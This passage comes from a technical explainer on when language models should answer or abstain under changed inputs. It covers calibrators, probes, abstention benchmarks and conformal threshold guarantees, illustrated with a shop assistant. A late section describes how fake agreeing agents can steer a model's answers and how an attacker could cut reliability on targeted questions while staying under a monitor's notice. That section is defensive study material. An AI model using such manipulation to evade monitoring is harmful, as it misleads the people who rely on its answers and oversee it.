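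The confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. It was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not low enough. When the probability was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% of the time if it came from elsewhere. A single threshold treats those two answers alike, so the system abstained too rarely on unfamiliar questions compared with familiar ones.

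Their remedy was a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It used only the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on examples from SQuAD and from a third set, different from the unfamiliar set in the test, to represent the new questions a developer can foresee. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping a given share of its answers right, averaged over 20 pairings of the third set and the unfamiliar one.

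| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's probability, after also training the model on the third set | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator recovered a useful part of the lost coverage, but most of the gap to a perfect ranking remained. It helped more when the third set resembled the unfamiliar one. With two sets built from web snippets, calibrating on either helped with the other, but no set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length partly indicates where a question came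 from, so a new source with passages of a familiar length might mislead the calibrator.

When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the plain probability, even if that source was unfamiliar. Much of the difficulty therefore came from comparing scores across sources, since the same score meant a different chance of being correct in each.

The shop could follow this approach by grading answers about products it doesn't sell yet, such as fans and vacuum cleaners, and training a calibrator on them along with its kettle and toaster answers. If it can already get real questions about air conditioners, it should probably train the assistant on those instead. Kamath and colleagues found that when they had examples from the unfamiliar set, training the model on them worked better than training a calibrator.

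Some of the remaining errors were acceptable answers that the automatic grading had rejected. These made up 62 of 100 confident errors in one pairing and 34 of 100 in another. A developer who sees confident errors on a new topic should read a sample of them before blaming the confidence score.

### What lowering confidence does

If a model is overconfident on new questions, a developer might try lowering all its scores. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores z by a constant τ before converting them to probabilities:

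pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers the model's confidence in its top choice. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to find the τ that gave the best calibration, then applied that τ to another 1,000.

With two options, the model's confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), where g is the gap between their raw scores. Suppose the gap is 2 on one question and 1 on another. With τ = 1, confidence is 88% on the first and 73% on the second. With τ = 2, it is 73% and 62%. The question with the larger gap ranks first at any τ. Any threshold on the τ = 2 scores therefore selects the same answers as some higher threshold on the τ = 1 scores, so changing τ doesn't affect which answers are selected at matched coverage.

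Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling preserves the order of the confidence scores, and therefore AUROC. This is always true with two options, but not always with three or more. Suppose the raw scores are 2, 0 and −20 on one question and 3, 0 and 0 on another. The model's confidence is 88% on the first and 91% on the second. At a temperature of τ = 2, these become 73% and 69%, which reverses their order. Such reversals depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, and nothing in the method makes them favour correct answers.

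A single temperature also can't correct confidence scores when the questions cover different topics. If a score of 0.6 means an 80% chance of being right on one topic and 45% on another, lowering both scores in the same way still leaves them equal, so the system can't use them to separate the two cases.

Lowering confidence inside the model has a more direct effect on whether it answers. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of Gemma 3 27B that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. The model abstained more when they pushed the states towards low confidence and less when they pushed the other way. They also asked four models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities, but were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A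 model that decides for itself when to abstain may therefore rely partly on the less accurate signal.

Other ways of reducing confidence do change the ranking, sometimes for the worse. Label smoothing, a common technique for training image classifiers, usually improves their accuracy. Ordinary training uses a target probability of 100% for the correct label and 0% for every other label. With ten labels, a typical amount of smoothing changes these targets to 91% for the correct label and 1% for each of the others.

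*Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (Xia et al., 2024) traces the harm to label smoothing's effect on the model's top choice. If that choice is correct, smoothing lowers its target from 100% to 91%, so training holds its score down. If it's wrong, smoothing raises its target from 0% to 1%, so training pushes its score down slightly less than before. The model therefore loses more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

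Xia and colleagues found this harm across a range of tasks and model designs. So a method that reduces overconfidence and improves accuracy can still make selective answering worse. They found that rescaling each image's raw scores by their overall size could recover lost performance. But they tested image classifiers, and the effect may be quite different in a language model.

Training for accuracy can weaken a language model's confidence signals too. In their October 2026 comparison of thresholds with trained abstention, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested three models before and after training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points across all three. The two Qwen models' confidence signals mostly changed little, but Llama 3.1 8B's often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

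For Llama on TriviaQA, this loss outweighed the gain in accuracy. The table compares risk at 73.9% coverage.

| How the system chose which answers to give | Before accuracy training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Probe on internal activity, retrained after the change | 8.2% | 6.0% |

The trained model answered more questions correctly, but its most consistent answers included more errors. At this coverage level, a developer who kept using semantic entropy would have ended up with a worse system. Retraining the probe solved the problem on familiar questions, but the probe may not work on unfamiliar ones.

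### How far a probe can travel

A probe learns which patterns in a model's internal activity go with right answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (April 2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to test whether those patterns hold beyond the probes' training data. They reported that most didn't hold for long.

The researchers kept the test questions the same and changed the data used to train the probe. With no shift, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. For a near shift, they trained the probe on a wide range of other datasets, including some for the same task. For larger shifts, they trained it on just one other dataset for the same task, or only on data for a different task, such as summarising articles when the test was answering questions.

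The score in the table is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. The results are averages for Llama 3.1 8B over three sets of short-answer questions. The last row is a simple baseline that uses the probability the model gave to its whole answer.

| Signal | Home | Near shift | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
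|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on middle-layer states | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on top-layer states | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Two-layer probe on attention and probabilities | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Density probe combined with the baseline | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On data similar to their training data, the best probes beat the baseline by 0.06. On the larger distribution shifts, every probe scored well below it, and some ranked wrong answers above right ones. Across both models in the study, only one probe beat the baseline on any shift, by 0.02. A team that tested only on familiar data would have picked a probe for a small gain and risked a much larger loss on unfamiliar data.

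The probability baseline's score is constant because it needs no training and the test questions never changed. The comparison shows how badly probes transfer, but it does not show that the probability ranks answers equally well on every topic. On longer answers, the probability did no better than chance, and the best probe's score fell from 0.32 when its training and test data matched to between 0.03 and 0.12 when they didn't. Grading the long answers with a language model instead of an automatic consistency score raised the scores on mismatched data to between 0.08 and 0.14, which is still weak.

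Some choices that hardly mattered when a probe was trained and tested on the same task mattered a lot when the tasks differed. In a smaller set of tests, averaged over two models, one probe averaged the internal states over the whole answer and another used only the last token. They scored 0.58 and 0.57 when trained on the task they were tested on, but 0.25 and 0.09 when trained on a different one. Same-task scores therefore gave almost no help in choosing between the two methods.

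After a shift, a new probe trained on the new data could still find information about correctness in the internal states, but the pattern that indicated a right answer had changed. So the shop may be able to fix this by retraining the probe on graded answers about air conditioners, but it can't assume that the kettle probe will work on them.

Stacey and colleagues also tried a compromise that uses the probe for familiar inputs and relies more on the plain probability as inputs become less familiar. For Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar inputs, 0.61 on the near shift and 0.57 on the other shifts. It did poorly on long answers, where the plain probability wasn't useful. It also ranked each answer against the whole test set, which a live system can't do because it doesn't have all the questions in advance.

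These results help explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether probes transfer. Of the papers Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. A probe may do well on a near shift because the test is easy.

### Which signals transfer

In *From Signals to Transfer* (June 2026), Srey, Wu and colleagues compared 19 kinds of signal that a probe can read, using five open models and seven sets of questions. Raw internal states and attention patterns did best when the probe was tested on the kind of questions it was trained on. They lost much of their lead when the questions changed. Compact summaries held up better, such as the model's ten highest probabilities or a measure of how much its internal states varied. Srey and colleagues suggest that the raw states carry more details specific to one task, which a probe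 can wrongly use as signs of a right answer.

More complex probes generally transferred worse than simple linear ones, probably for the same reason. Adding training examples from the original domain also had limited value. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 graded answers, which is encouraging for a shop that must grade answers about each new product.

Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on token probabilities alone did poorly on a different task, while Srey and colleagues found that some probability summaries transferred relatively well. They summarised the probabilities in different ways and used different tasks, which may explain the difference. Both groups agree that the best signal on the original task is often not the best one on other tasks.

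Srey and colleagues then tried a harder change. They trained probes on short questions and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On average, the best probes were about as good as methods that need no training, including some that sample five answers to each question. But the results varied by model and subject, and a signal that worked on one subject could be close to chance on another. The shop should check each product type separately, because a probe that does well on average could still be useless on one of them.

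### Confident errors that follow a pattern

A better probe won't catch an error if the model's confidence comes from the same source as when it's right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies errors caused by spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that often hold but don't determine the answer. For example, a surname may be common in one country, but that doesn't prove that a person with that surname was born there.

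The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They controlled how strongly a person's surname was linked to one of these facts. At a strength of 0, the surname was unrelated to the fact, and at 0.9 it determined the fact nine times out of ten. They trained small models on some of the people and asked about others who weren't in the training data.

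As the correlation became stronger, the models guessed from the surname with more confidence, and every method of detecting the guesses got worse, including measures of the model's uncertainty and probes on its internal states. Training on "I don't know" examples also became less effective, with the models declining fewer questions about unknown people and giving fewer right answers about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

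Researchers can't directly set the strength of a correlation in real training data, so Wang and colleagues roughly estimated it by measuring how often the subject of a question and the subject of the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. On a set of factual questions, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was high, including when they were wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods were barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because subjects can also appear together when the answer is true.

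These errors resemble the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to train away, and a change of inputs could make them more common. Suppose every kettle and toaster from one brand has a two-year warranty. The assistant can answer warranty questions about them correctly from the brand alone, so its confidence seems justified in testing. But the same brand's air conditioners have a one-year warranty. If the assistant applies the old pattern to them, it may answer "two years" in all ten of its samples, and a threshold based on agreement between samples will accept the wrong answer.

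Wang and colleagues argue from a simplified mathematical model that this problem is hard to avoid. A model that only memorised its examples would show obvious uncertainty about new ones, but it couldn't generalise. Generalising requires using correlations, some of which won't hold in every case. Testers can check for this problem by finding patterns that are true of all the current products and writing questions about products that break them.

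### Questions that need an "I don't know"

Low confidence in an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the question is unanswerable, and a model can be confident about a question that has no answer. Kamath and colleagues tested how closely detecting a model's errors is related to detecting unanswerable questions. Training their model on unanswerable questions hardly changed how well its confidence identified its own errors. When they used low confidence to identify unanswerable questions, the calibrator scored 54.0%, only a little above the 48.9% from giving every question the same verdict. A system that does well at one of these tasks may therefore do badly at the other.

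*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six kinds. The examples below come from the shop.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Will people still use kettles in 2100?" |
| False premise | "How do I change the water filter in my toaster?" |
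| The answer may have changed since training | "What is the cheapest kettle this week?" |
| Subjective | "Which toaster looks nicest?" |
| Missing facts in the context | "I need 20 grams of descaler per litre. How much is that for my kettle?" |
| Unclear intent | "How do I reset it?" |

"Abstention" is broader here than elsewhere because it also includes responses that point out the problem, add a suitable caveat or answer only part of the question. That's sensible when a customer asks how to reset "it", since a useful assistant would ask which appliance they mean.

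Performance varied greatly between datasets. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset about things nobody knows, but almost none of those in MediQ, a set of medical questions. A developer who tested only on the first dataset would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. No model was best on every dataset, and bigger models weren't reliably better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score.

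Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to reason at length made them less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the models these were fine-tuned from, and abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are meant to be strongest. s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, so an accuracy test would have shown only the improvement.

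The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but didn't make it better at abstaining, and made it worse at abstaining on one dataset. Li and Gu saw similar behaviour in a small Qwen model before they trained it on the payphone problem.

An earlier stage of training may contribute to this. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage. Training on example responses and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those whose context was missing facts. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct, then reduced abstention. If every training question has an answer, the model is never rewarded for recognizing an unanswerable one.

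The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, so it isn't a general estimate of how much reasoning training worsens abstention. The language model that judged whether a response counted as abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A system prompt listing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing much unnecessary abstention.

All the models in that study date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra abstained only slightly more often when the right option was missing, which suggests that the problem persists. But that test covered only one kind of unanswerable question, and results varied widely between datasets, which makes it risky to generalise.

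### Comparing one model before and after

To find out whether a hallucination fix makes a language model more brittle, researchers need to test the model before and after the fix, on changed inputs and at matched coverage. Xia and colleagues compared image classifiers trained separately with and without label smoothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared language models before and after training at matched coverage, but on familiar kinds of question. The tests of TruthRL and of training with the Brier score used unfamiliar questions but didn't match coverage. These results show that some training can damage confidence signals, but not how often hallucination fixes make language models more brittle.

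Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, show why the comparison has to be made question by question. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Because this training can change which problems a model can solve, they retested the models after training and judged the models' decisions against the new results.

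One version of Qwen3-4B was trained on examples with explanations written by a stronger model. It attempted 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. A version trained with rewards decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

Some training also damaged the ability the model was supposed to assess. Models that learned only the labels "solve" and "delegate" kept an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Those trained with rewards kept essentially all of it. Yang and colleagues also report that the learned decisions carried over to unfamiliar datasets. They measured decision quality but not the error rate at matched coverage, so a developer would still need to measure that error rate.

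The shop's developers need four results, so they grade both the original assistant and the tuned one on familiar questions and on questions about air conditioners. For each set of questions, they adjust the original assistant's threshold so that it answers as many questions as the tuned one. Suppose both assistants answer 700 questions in each set.

| Assistant | Wrong on kettles and toasters | Wrong on air conditioners | Increase |
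|---|---|---|---|
| Original with a threshold | 84 (12%) | 245 (35%) | 23 points |
| Tuned | 35 (5%) | 210 (30%) | 25 points |

On air conditioners, the original assistant's error rate rises by almost as many points as the tuned assistant's, so the new topic explains most of the increase. The tuned assistant's rate is six times as high as on the familiar topic, but this is therefore weak evidence of severe brittleness. It still makes fewer errors than the original, and with samples of this size, the two-point difference between the increases could easily be chance.

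If the original assistant had got only 175 (25%) of its air-conditioner answers wrong, tuning would have helped on familiar products but hurt on the new one. The shop might then prefer to keep the original assistant for air conditioners.

The developers should also run the original with its old threshold. Matching coverage on the new questions helps to explain a failure, but it uses information that the shop won't have on the day it starts selling air conditioners. The test with the old threshold shows what customers would get that day. If that test gives poor results and the matched test gives good ones, the scores still rank the answers well and the shop mainly needs a new threshold. If both give poor results, the shop needs a better confidence signal, a better source of answers or a person to take over.

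## Setting an answer threshold that holds under shift

With enough graded answers, a developer can choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee, such as "at most 10% of the answers given are wrong". But the guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the graded ones. In tests from 2026, thresholds chosen this way often missed their targets after the inputs changed. Several fixes helped, mostly by making the system answer fewer questions.

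### Keeping a set of possible answers

Many of these guarantees come from conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a way to quantify uncertainty that assumes nothing about the model and little about the data. The most common version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

Suppose the shop's assistant routes complaints to one of four departments and gives each department a probability. The shop takes 99 old complaints and looks up the right department for each. It scores each complaint as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave the right department, so a high score means a bad prediction. It then finds the 90th lowest score, say 0.7. For each new complaint, it keeps every department with a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7.

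The set will include the right department at least 90% of the time. A new complaint's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest old score. In general, with n graded examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

This argument needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that swapping the new complaint with any of the old ones wouldn't change any probabilities. In practice, the same mix of customers has to ask the same kinds of questions, and the model, its prompt and its documents have to stay the same. A new product line would violate this assumption, but ordinary chance variation wouldn't.

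Statisticians call the share of sets that include the right answer "coverage". "Hit rate" is a safer name here because "coverage" could be confused with the share of questions a system answers.

A high hit rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose the assistant acts alone only when its set contains one department. Of 100 complaints, 70 get a single department, which is wrong for 10 of them. The other 30 get two departments, including the right one. The hit rate is 90%, as promised, but one in seven of the decisions the assistant makes alone is wrong.

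### Removing doubtful claims from a draft

A written answer can contain several claims, and listing every possible answer isn't practical. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove the least certain claims from a draft until the rest is likely to be true. They call this conformal factuality.

Suppose the assistant's draft about a kettle contains four claims. Their confidence scores are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim scored 0.6 is false. The cutoff for this draft is 0.6, since every claim scored above that is true. It also removes the true claim scored 0.4. The developer finds the cutoff for each graded draft, then picks a single cutoff high enough for most of the drafts. With 50 graded drafts and a 90% target, that is the 46th lowest of the 50 cutoffs.

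If new questions are exchangeable with the graded ones, at least 90% of the edited answers will contain no false claim. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the answers are useful. With GPT-4, the method kept most of the claims and raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems.

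### Certifying a threshold

For an assistant that either gives one answer or abstains, the most useful guarantee limits selective risk directly. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a general way to do this. The developer first chooses a target error rate, α, and the permitted chance, δ, that an unlucky sample leads to accepting a threshold whose true error rate is above α. The developer then presumes that each candidate threshold's true error rate is above α, and accepts the threshold only if the graded answers are strong evidence against that.

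Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models that abstain. One of their tests uses an exact binomial upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate u for which:

P(k or fewer errors in n answers) = δ

Suppose the shop wants at most 10% of its answers to be wrong and sets δ to 10%. It grades answers to 1,000 new kettle and toaster questions and tests four thresholds, starting with the strictest.

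| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% | Accept |
| 0.90 | 500 | 35 | 7.0% | 8.7% | Accept |
| 0.85 | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 9.6% | Accept |
| 0.80 | 700 | 70 | 10.0% | 11.6% | Reject |

The shop uses 0.85, the loosest threshold that passed. If the true error rate at that threshold were 9.6%, a sample of 600 answers would contain 48 or fewer errors only 10% of the time. At 0.80 the observed rate equals the target, but the true rate could easily be higher.

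Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The shop can control this risk by fixing the order of the tests before it looks at the grades and stopping at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this procedure needs no further correction. Dong and Shinnou instead divide δ by the number of candidates, which allows any order but makes each test harder to pass. With four candidates, this division raises the bound at 0.85 to 10.5%, so the shop has to use 0.90 and gives 100 fewer answers.

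Testing in order can fail at the first step if the strictest threshold lets through too few answers. If it had let through only 20, all of them right, its upper bound would still have been 10.9%, so the test would have failed and the shop would have certified nothing. The shop should therefore start with a threshold that lets through enough answers to have a good chance of passing.

Even when the inputs don't change, the guarantee depends on the details of the procedure. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires candidate thresholds fixed in advance and δ divided among them, but their pseudocode tries every observed score and leaves δ undivided. A developer who copied the pseudocode would not have the guarantee they proved. A simpler published rule accepts the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of answers. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration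 for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact counterexample in which this rule exceeds its target without any shift. The observed error rate can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so a search through every threshold may stop at one where the rate is low by chance. Their own procedure starts from a certified threshold and loosens it only slightly.

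The shop's guarantee is also an average over all its questions, so the assistant could meet the 10% target overall while getting 30% of its answers about faults wrong. None of these calculations used an air-conditioner question, so the result doesn't limit the error rate on air conditioners.

### Calibrating on another model's drafts

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested what happens to conformal factuality when the graded examples come from the wrong source. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, wrote biographies, solved mathematics problems and answered Natural Questions, each with a reference text to work from.

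They set the cutoff in two ways, using either 50 examples from the model's own outputs or 50 that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With GPT-4's examples, the share of Qwen's answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was largest in mathematics.

Some scorers did hold up for Qwen. They used a small model to check whether the reference text supports each claim. But they also deleted many more true claims, and they behaved differently with the other two models. A developer who replaces the model behind a product therefore can't assume that the old cutoff, or even the old scorer, still works.

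Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in Qwen's biographies with plausible false ones. As the share rose, factuality dropped sharply below target. Adding false claims to the graded examples brought factuality back to target, but only if there were enough of them. When 25% of true claims were replaced in the test but only 10% in the graded examples, factuality stayed far below target. When 25% were replaced in both, the cutoff became so strict that many more answers ended up empty.

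### Ten kinds of changed input

The widest test of certified thresholds under shift is *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026). It studied models that choose from a list of options, as the shop's assistant does when it routes complaints. The main experiments used two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, each trained three times with different random seeds.

The team tested each model in ten changed environments:

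- Three had new topics: 77 kinds of banking request, 20 kinds of financial news, and exam questions.
- Two had familiar news stories in a different mix.
- One added requests that none of the usual options covered.
- Four changed the options by reordering them, rewording them, adding a near-duplicate or removing the right one.

Before setting any thresholds, the team fine-tuned the models on familiar tasks and applied temperature scaling. This reduced calibration error across the changed environments from 0.289 to 0.087 for the small model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. Correcting overconfidence therefore made both models less brittle by this measure, but it didn't make them accurate on every new topic. On banking requests, the small model's calibration error fell from 0.472 to 0.108 while its accuracy rose only from 18.4% to 19.2%, so it still got most requests wrong, though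 with much less confidence.

The team then compared ways of deciding when to answer, with a target of at most 10% of answers wrong. They left out the environment with no correct option, since every answer there is wrong. Nine environments and three training runs gave 27 tests per model. The figures below are average coverage, average selective risk and the number of tests that missed the target.

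| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option, certified threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 |
| Conformal set, answering if it holds one option | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 |
| Full system's score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% / 5.8% / 3 | 52.7% / 3.8% / 2 |

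The learned score predicts errors from several signals, including the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Within each environment, it ranked right and wrong answers about as well as the plain probability did. Its advantage was probably that its scores were more comparable across environments. A top probability of 0.5 is weak evidence that an answer is right when there are two options, but much stronger evidence when there are 77. The conformal sets often missed the target because they guarantee a hit rate, not an error rate.

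The full system adds more signals and applies a stricter threshold to inputs that a detector flags as unfamiliar. These additions made little difference, and on the larger model the full system missed the target more often than the simpler learned score.

Saeed and colleagues got better results with a blunter approach. They certified one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two stand-ins for new topics, then applied the stricter one to every input. On the larger model, this cut the misses from 6 to 2 but lowered coverage by 7.4 points. With a 20% target on the small model, it cut them from 12 to 4 and lowered coverage by 10.4 points. The team noticed this pattern only after running the experiments, so it needs to be confirmed on other shifts.

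With a 5% target, the full system had no misses, but only because it answered almost nothing. Coverage was 0.0% for the small model and 1.4% for the larger one. The sample used to certify a threshold was too small to show that the error rate was at most 5% unless the answers were almost perfect. In one run, the strictest threshold failed, which ended the sequence of tests before it reached looser thresholds that would have passed.

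No threshold could make the small model reliable on banking requests or financial news, because even its most confident 5% of decisions there were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the right option was removed, the full system declined only about 40% of cases and answered the rest wrongly.

### Noticing a change and updating the model

Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms that monitor a stream of decisions. None of the alarms based on confidence or on how unusual the inputs looked could detect a change in the mix of cases. An alarm that compared the mix of the model's answers with the usual mix caught 95% of these changes for the small model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 decisions. It also went off in 6% to 10% of streams in which nothing had changed. The shop could use the same method by counting how many complaints go to each department.

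Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm usually helped. On the exam questions, the share of streams that missed the 10% target fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But for the small model on requests that the options might not cover, that share rose from 20% to 38%. There, the stricter threshold removed most of the answers without making the remaining answers any safer.

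When graded examples of a new topic arrive, the system trains on them and keeps the update only if accuracy on 80 held-out questions improves by more than chance would easily explain and accuracy on older topics falls by no more than five points. In every run, the system rejected an update on familiar data, from which the model had nothing new to learn.

The small model ended with an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other ways of updating it. Most of that gain came from the training method, which included reusing old examples, and removing the gate lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. On the larger model, the gate blocked useful progress by rejecting the financial-news update in all three runs, because 80 questions were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points. The model finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the alternatives, though differences that small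 could be due to chance.

After the updates, the team certified a new threshold for each topic on 160 graded examples. The larger model could then answer 67.0% of the requests that the options might not cover, with a 3.5% error rate. Under the old threshold, it could answer none of them. But the small model missed the target on familiar tasks, with 11.6% of its answers wrong, and neither model could answer any banking requests. Saeed and colleagues recommend more held-out questions and more graded examples for strong models, because updates improve these models only slightly and small gains are hard to confirm. They tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

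### Giving more weight to similar questions

A developer may have questions about a new topic before anyone has graded the answers. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to tell these new questions from the old graded ones, then give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones.

Suppose the shop has graded 90 questions about kettles and 10 about fans, and its customers have begun asking about air conditioners. The classifier might give each kettle question a weight of 0.5 and each fan question a weight of 5, for a total of 95. The method then adds one imaginary example, on which the model does as badly as possible, and gives it the largest weight, 5. This brings the total to 100, half of which belongs to the fan questions. To reach a 90% hit rate, the cutoff has to cover 90 of the 95 units of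 real weight, or about 95%.

The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because ten fan questions now carry most of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 33, so the 100 graded questions provide only about as much precision as 33 equally weighted ones.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below the 90% target hit rate on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Weighting raised every model's median hit rate and helped most where the shortfall was largest. It also made the answer sets modestly larger, which would mean more complaints for a person to sort out.

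The method doesn't restore the full guarantee. Under its proof, the guarantee can fall short by an amount that depends on how differently the confidence scores behave on the new topic, which the developer can't measure without graded answers on that topic. If the assistant confidently applies a kettle rule to air conditioners, the questions may look similar while the same score goes with a different chance of being correct.

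If the mix of questions may change, a developer can set a separate threshold for each kind. If at most 5% of answers about routine matters are wrong, and at most 5% of answers about faults, then at most 5% will be wrong in any mix of the two. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) goes further by adjusting the threshold to features of each prompt, such as its difficulty. In a simulation, a single threshold failed too often on hard prompts and was needlessly cautious on easy ones, while the adjusted threshold stayed close to the target for both. But an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without further assumptions, and even a weaker guarantee needs exchangeable data.

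### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models while each answered multiple-choice questions alone. When they then showed the models an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the hit rate fell from 90% to 74%. It rose slightly when the other agents disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer.

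The drop was much larger on some questions than the average suggests. Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system. On questions where this system had low confidence but its sets usually still included the right answer, the hit rate fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the right answers. By targeting the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, they could lower the hit rate on those questions from 92% to 52%. The overall rate would only fall from 90% to 86%, which a monitor might not flag.

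Weighting doesn't help because the questions haven't changed, so every old example gets the same weight. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four well below target. Recalibrating with the misleading agents present brought the hit rate back to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when one option remains would then have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when no other agents were present. The developer would also need to know in advance which questions an attacker will target.

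This matters for the shop if the assistant reads other agents' answers, such as those of a supplier's chatbot, before it gives its own. It may be safest to record the assistant's answer and confidence before it sees theirs.

### Which repairs suit which changes

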